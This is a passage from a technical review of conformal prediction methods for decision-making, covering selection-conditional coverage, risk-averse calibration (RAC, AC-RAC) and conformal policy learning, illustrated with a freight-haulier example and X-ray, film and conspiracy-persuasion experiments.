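With 100 new loads and a twentieth ratio of 50, the estimate for the top 20 is 10%. The company can look at the estimates for every k and choose the combination of size and risk it prefers.

The guarantee is that the true share of false picks, divided by the estimated share, averages at most 1. The estimate can still be too low on average. A method would meet the guarantee if it estimated 10% half the time, when none of its picks were false, and 50% the other half, when all of them were. Its estimates would average 30%, but the true share would average 50%. Zhu and Simeone prove that such gaps disappear as the calibration and test sets grow.

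In the experiments on job recruitment and space shuttle sensor data, the average ratio was below 1 and closer to 1 than with the other valid methods. Simply choosing q after seeing the data pushed the average ratio above 1. Splitting the calibration data was valid, but on the shuttle data it often failed to select the required number of cases.

### What stands in the way for a policy

These methods are less suited to a policy that chooses among ten hauliers than to a rule that accepts or rejects loads, because each record contains only one haulier's bill. If a random rota had assigned the hauliers, the policy's choice would match the recorded haulier in about 100 of 999 records, and JOMI could use only those. If the dispatcher favoured some hauliers, the matching records would also overrepresent them. Requiring coverage for each haulier separately would divide the matching records into still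 smaller groups.

Turning loads down creates a similar gap in the records, because the company stops receiving bills for the loads its rule rejects. It can recalibrate a stricter rule on the loads it has accepted, but it has no outcomes for the extra loads that a looser rule would accept. A company that expects to loosen its rule would have to keep accepting some loads at random.

A rule that rarely selects a case requires many records, even when the records are complete. If a rule accepts 1% of loads, 999 records contain about ten comparable cases, fewer than the 19 needed for a finite 95% bound. The company would need about 2,700 records for a 95% chance of a finite bound.

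Learned policies add computation. If the company trained its policy on the calibration bills, the training is part of the rule, so JOMI requires retraining the policy after every swap. With 999 records, that means 999 training runs for each new load and each trial bill. Training on separate records avoids this but leaves fewer for calibration.

The hardest case is a rule that uses the recalibrated bound itself. In the earlier example, suppose the company accepts a load when its ordinary bound is at most €1,064, which again means a predicted bill of at most €900. Recalibration raises the margin from €164 to €223, so the bound on a load predicted at €890 rises from €1,054 to €1,113, above the €1,064 limit. If the company now rejects that load, its selection becomes stricter, and a margin of €223 is too small for the loads it still accepts.

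Repeating the process with unlimited data leads to a margin of about €255. The company then accepts only loads predicted to cost €810 or less, which cuts the share it accepts from 24% to 9%. With limited data, each round of this search reuses the calibration bills. JOMI could be applied with the whole search as the rule, but this would produce another bound, which might be over the budget.

Sometimes no finite margin works. For example, if every true bill is just above the budget, only loads with failed bounds can pass. OnlineSCI, which allows rules that depend on the current threshold, has a similar problem. After enough failures, the threshold can rise so high that the rule selects nothing, so no new outcomes arrive and the threshold stays there. The paper proves that no method can rule this out while also bounding the share of failures on every possible sequence and giving informative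 sets, and it suggests restarting the procedure with the data collected so far.

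## Guarantees for the action chosen, 2025 to 2026

The risk in choosing among ten hauliers arises because their cost bounds can fail separately. It disappears if all ten bills depend on a single unknown quantity that the choice of haulier doesn't affect. If the company computes all ten bounds from a valid range for that quantity, they all hold whenever the quantity falls within the range.

### One set for an outcome that every action shares

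*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions of this kind. A doctor choosing a treatment may not know which illness y a patient has, but the illness does not depend on the choice. The doctor knows the utility u(a, y), which scores how well treatment a works against illness y. A conformal method supplies a set C(x) that contains the true illness with probability at least 1 − α. The doctor then applies the max-min rule, picking the treatment whose lowest utility over that set is highest.

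Suppose a freight bill depends only on how long the trip takes, and every haulier would take equally long. The company predicts eight hours, with a 95% conformal interval of six to ten.

| Haulier | Price | Bill for 8 hours | Highest bill for 6 to 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 an hour | €800 | €1,000 |
| B | €950 fixed | €950 | €950 |
| C | €500 plus €40 an hour | €820 | €900 |

Haulier A has the lowest predicted bill, but the max-min rule books C, with a bound of €900. To see why this bound keeps its 95%, let c(a, y) be haulier a's bill for a trip of y hours, and let U(x, a) be the highest value of c(a, y) over the interval C(x). If the true duration is in the interval, then c(a, y) ≤ U(x, a) for every haulier at once, including the one the company books. Therefore

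Pr(chosen haulier's bill ≤ its bound) ≥ Pr(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves the same result for utilities. The argument holds however the company chooses and for any number of hauliers, so the company can book the haulier with the lowest of 100 bounds without a Bonferroni correction. The records are also complete, because they give the duration of every past trip, whichever haulier drove.

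If α is below 50%, the max-min rule is the best choice for a decision-maker who knows only the sets and wants the highest average guaranteed utility. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, with well-designed sets, the rule does as well as the best policy based on the full distribution of the data.

Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), approximates those sets. It gives more coverage to cases where extra coverage reduces utility only slightly and less to cases where it reduces utility a lot, then tunes a single number so that average coverage reaches the target. In a test on chest X-rays, a policy that maximised expected utility under a calibrated model took no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. RAC reduced this to below 10% at α = 2%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. In a film recommendation test, RAC at α = 5% made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users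 had rated 1 or 2, and its average utility was 15% lower.

The max-min rule ignores what happens when the true outcome is outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead minimise the worst expected loss consistent with the coverage. If an action's worst loss is L_in inside the set and L_out outside it, this is

L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0).

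If a border closure could stretch the freight trip to 48 hours, the formula gives €1,190 for haulier A, €950 for B and €976 for C, so the company should choose the fixed price. The derivation assumes 95% coverage in every situation, which conformal methods can't generally guarantee. Wang and Dobriban therefore apply the rule to sets whose coverage holds only on average, and use experiments to show that it still helps.

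### When the action changes the outcome

The one-event argument applies only if all the actions share one outcome and the cost of every action is known. If some hauliers drive more slowly than others, there are ten unknown durations, and their ten intervals can fail separately. Covering all ten durations at once would again require wider margins, and each record contains only one duration.

The same limitation arises in medicine, where the patient's illness is the same whichever treatment is chosen, but recovery depends on the treatment. Zheng and Jin's paper on counterfactual decisions handles such cases by building one set per action. It requires coverage only for the action that the max-min rule picks from those sets, a condition they call policy-coupled coverage. Requiring coverage under every possible policy is stricter, but they prove that the best achievable guaranteed utility is the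 same. Their method calibrates in two stages with weighted records and has a finite-sample guarantee, though the guarantee is an average over all the decisions the policy makes.

### What the average can hide

As with a rule that accepts only a few loads, an action that the policy chooses in 10% of cases can fail in half of them while total failure stays at 5%. The X-ray experiment shows how the max-min rule can concentrate failures in this way. It used these utilities, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT:

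| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

When the set contains two or more conditions, ordering more tests has the best worst case. The rule therefore takes no action only when the set contains "normal" alone, and if that set is wrong, a sick patient goes untreated. A set containing all four conditions can't be wrong, and it always leads to more tests. Failures are therefore concentrated in decisions based on small sets, including the most dangerous decision, which is to take no action.

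### Coverage for every action

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require

Pr(y is in C(x) | the policy chose action a) ≥ 1 − α, for every action a.

This is selection-conditional coverage for all the actions at once, and it implies the average guarantee. It is hard to achieve because the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine which cases are used to calibrate the sets. Suppose too many untreated patients turn out to be ill. Raising their coverage adds an illness to some of the "normal" sets, and the rule then sends those patients for tests. This changes both groups, so both need recalibrating.

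The method, Action-Conditional Risk-Averse Calibration (AC-RAC), gives each action its own threshold λₐ and sets all the thresholds together:

1. For each case and each coverage level t, use the model's probabilities to find the action that guarantees the highest utility with probability t. Call that utility θ(x, t).
2. Pick the t that maximises θ(x, t) + λₐ(t − (1 − α)), where a is the best action at that t. A higher λₐ puts more weight on coverage for that action.
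3. Put into the set every outcome for which the chosen action's utility is at least θ(x, t).
4. For each calibration case and action, find the lowest λₐ at which the true outcome enters the set. This is the case's score for that action.
5. Add the new case with a trial outcome, and choose the thresholds that minimise the average pinball loss over all n + 1 cases. Keep the trial outcome if the resulting set contains it, then repeat for every other possible outcome.

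The pinball loss compares each case's score with the threshold for the action that case receives. At α = 5%, a threshold adds 0.95 to the loss if it is one unit below the score and 0.05 if it is one unit above. As long as the actions stay the same, raising an action's threshold reduces the loss until the threshold covers 95% of that action's cases. Under exchangeability, the same balance holds for the new case.

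The theorem gives coverage of at least 1 − α for each action. With k actions, independent cases and no tied scores, it also gives an upper limit of

1 − α + k/((n + 1) × Pr(a)).

The X-ray study had about 2,100 calibration images and four actions. For an action chosen in 91% of cases, the upper limit is 0.2 percentage points above the target. For one chosen in 2.72% of cases, the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

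The proof has two gaps. First, it assumes the balance holds wherever the loss is lowest, but the loss jumps when a case switches action, which can move the minimum to a point where coverage is too low. In practice the researchers adjust each threshold directly until coverage reaches 95%, which avoids this problem if the adjustment converges. Second, the theorem refers to the action chosen from the final set, whereas the proof uses the action obtained when the trial outcome is the true one. The two actions can differ because each trial outcome has its own thresholds, although this should matter less with more calibration data.

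### Experiments on X-rays and films

Zhu and colleagues repeated both earlier experiments at α = 5%, averaging over 40 random seeds. On the X-rays, AC-RAC was the only method with valid coverage for every action, while RAC and two standard conformal scores covered some actions too often and others too rarely. AC-RAC's guaranteed utility was slightly lower than RAC's. The table gives more detailed results.

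| X-ray results at α = 5% | RAC | AC-RAC |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 30.94% | 4.87% |
| Antibiotics | 0.68% | 1.11% |
| Quarantine | 0.00% | 2.72% |
| More tests | 68.38% | 91.31% |
| Mean set size, out of four conditions | 3.252 | 3.373 |
| Critical errors, share of all patients | 3.99% | 0.35% |

Only "no action" has utilities of 0 or 1, so the critical errors are presumably sick patients left untreated. If so, they made up about 13% of RAC's untreated patients, although RAC's overall coverage was 95.3%. For AC-RAC the figure is about 7%, or 15 of 206 patients. A 5% rate would give 10, and chance can easily explain the difference.

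AC-RAC seems overly cautious in the actions it chose, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it isn't because set sizes rose by only 3.7%. It sent 91% of patients for more tests, up from 68%, and left far fewer untreated. Sending everyone for tests would have avoided all the critical errors without any calibration. But AC-RAC was also the only method that ever chose quarantine, for 115 of the 4,234 test patients, so it didn't simply fall back on the safest action.

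In the film experiment, the utility of recommending a film was its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. AC-RAC was again the only method with valid coverage for both actions. It substantially reduced bad recommendations, and its average utility was within 5% of RAC's.

The guarantee covers only a finite list of actions because each action needs its own threshold and enough calibration cases. On the X-ray task expanded to ten actions, AC-RAC had a critical error rate of 0.21%, compared with 4.70% for RAC. A company with a continuous range of actions could divide it into a grid and keep the guarantee for the grid points. Making the threshold a smooth function of the action would need a new proof. AC-RAC also assumes that all actions share one outcome, so it can't calibrate ten separate bills.

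### Treating only when harm is unlikely

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, allow the action to change the outcome, but they consider only two actions and two outcomes. A person either receives a treatment or doesn't, and the result is either good or bad. The treatment harms a person who would have had a good result without it and has a bad one with it. The guarantee is

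Pr(the policy treats the person and the treatment harms them) ≤ α.

The freight company could use this to decide when to replace its usual haulier with a particular rival. A good result is a bill within budget, and harm occurs when a load goes over budget with the rival but wouldn't have done so with the usual haulier. No record can show this harm directly, because only one of the two hauliers carried each load.

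Conformal policy learning (CPL) handles the missing outcome with a cautious flag. It flags every load on which the rival went over budget and every load on which the usual haulier stayed within it. A load that the rival would harm gets a flag whichever haulier carried it, so the flags can overcount harm but never miss any. If a coin toss assigned the hauliers in the records, the method then takes three steps:

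1. Use a model fitted on separate data to rank loads by how safe the rival looks.
2. Compute a conformal p-value as in conformal selection, but count the flagged calibration loads that look at least as safe as the new one.
3. Book the rival only if the p-value is at most α.

If 24 of the 999 calibration loads are flagged and look at least as safe, the p-value is 25/1,000, or 0.025, so the company would book the rival at α = 5%.

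The proof uses an ideal p-value, computed from the true harms, including the new load's. By exchangeability, this ideal p-value is at most α with probability at most α. If the rival would harm the new load, the p-value computed from the flags is at least as large as the ideal one, because the flags include every true harm. Harm and a p-value this small therefore occur together with probability at most α. The guarantee holds even if the ranking is poor, because flagged loads that wrongly look safe raise the p-values of the loads ranked near them.

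CPL reduces the overcounting by calibrating, for each kind of load, on the records of the haulier that give the tighter limit on harm. If the rival goes over budget on 10% of short trips and the usual haulier stays within budget on 90%, harm on short trips can't exceed 10%. The rival's records flag 10% of these trips and the usual haulier's flag 90%, so CPL uses the rival's. Choosing the wrong records makes the policy more cautious than necessary, but it remains valid. If the outcome models become accurate as the data grow, CPL approaches the highest welfare (the share of good results) possible under the worst-case harm limit.

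The guarantee is weaker for observational data, where the limit on harm holds only in large samples and only if at least one of two models is correct, the model of past assignments or the model of outcomes.

### Harm among the people treated

The guarantee counts harm as a share of all cases, including those where the policy changes nothing. At α = 5%, the company could book the rival for a random 5% of loads and satisfy the guarantee even if every one of those bookings did harm. To keep harm to 5% of the rival's loads, the company would have to set α to 5% of the share of loads it gives the rival, but lowering α also lowers that share.

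Jin and Egami tested CPL in four simulated settings with a 10% harm limit, 500 to 2,000 labelled cases and 200 runs each. Two versions of CPL, one maximising welfare and the other the number of people treated, kept harm close to the limit. Three alternatives far exceeded it, though one of them, a standard method that maximises welfare, doesn't try to limit harm. The simulations made harm as common as the outcome rates allowed, which is a demanding test for CPL but violates an assumption of another of the alternatives. In simulated observational data, CPL could exceed its limit moderately when both of its models were wrong.

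Jin and Egami also applied CPL to an experiment that Costello and colleagues published in 2024. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, then had either a persuasive conversation with a GPT model, which tried to talk them out of it, or a neutral one. A good result was a belief score below 50 afterwards. Harm means that a participant would have scored below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. The limit on harm was 2.5%, and the test group had 667 people.

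| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm, share of all 667 (standard error) | Good results (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% (1.1) | 27.4% (2.2) |
| CPL, maximising welfare | 605 | 2.5% (0.9) | 25.4% (2.5) |
| CPL, maximising treatment | 615 | 2.1% (0.9) | 25.0% (2.3) |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% (0.02) | 10.4% (1.8) |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% (1.9) |

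Both versions treated over 90% of the group, so the harm rate among the treated was close to the overall rate, at about 2.7% for the version that maximised welfare.

True harm from treating everyone could be below the 2.5% limit, although the paper concludes that treating everyone breaks it. The harm estimates count flags, so they estimate an upper bound on harm, and the 3.9% estimate for treating everyone has a standard error of 1.1 points. The study shows that CPL can treat most people under a strict limit, but it can't establish that leaving out the other 50 or 60 people protected any of them.
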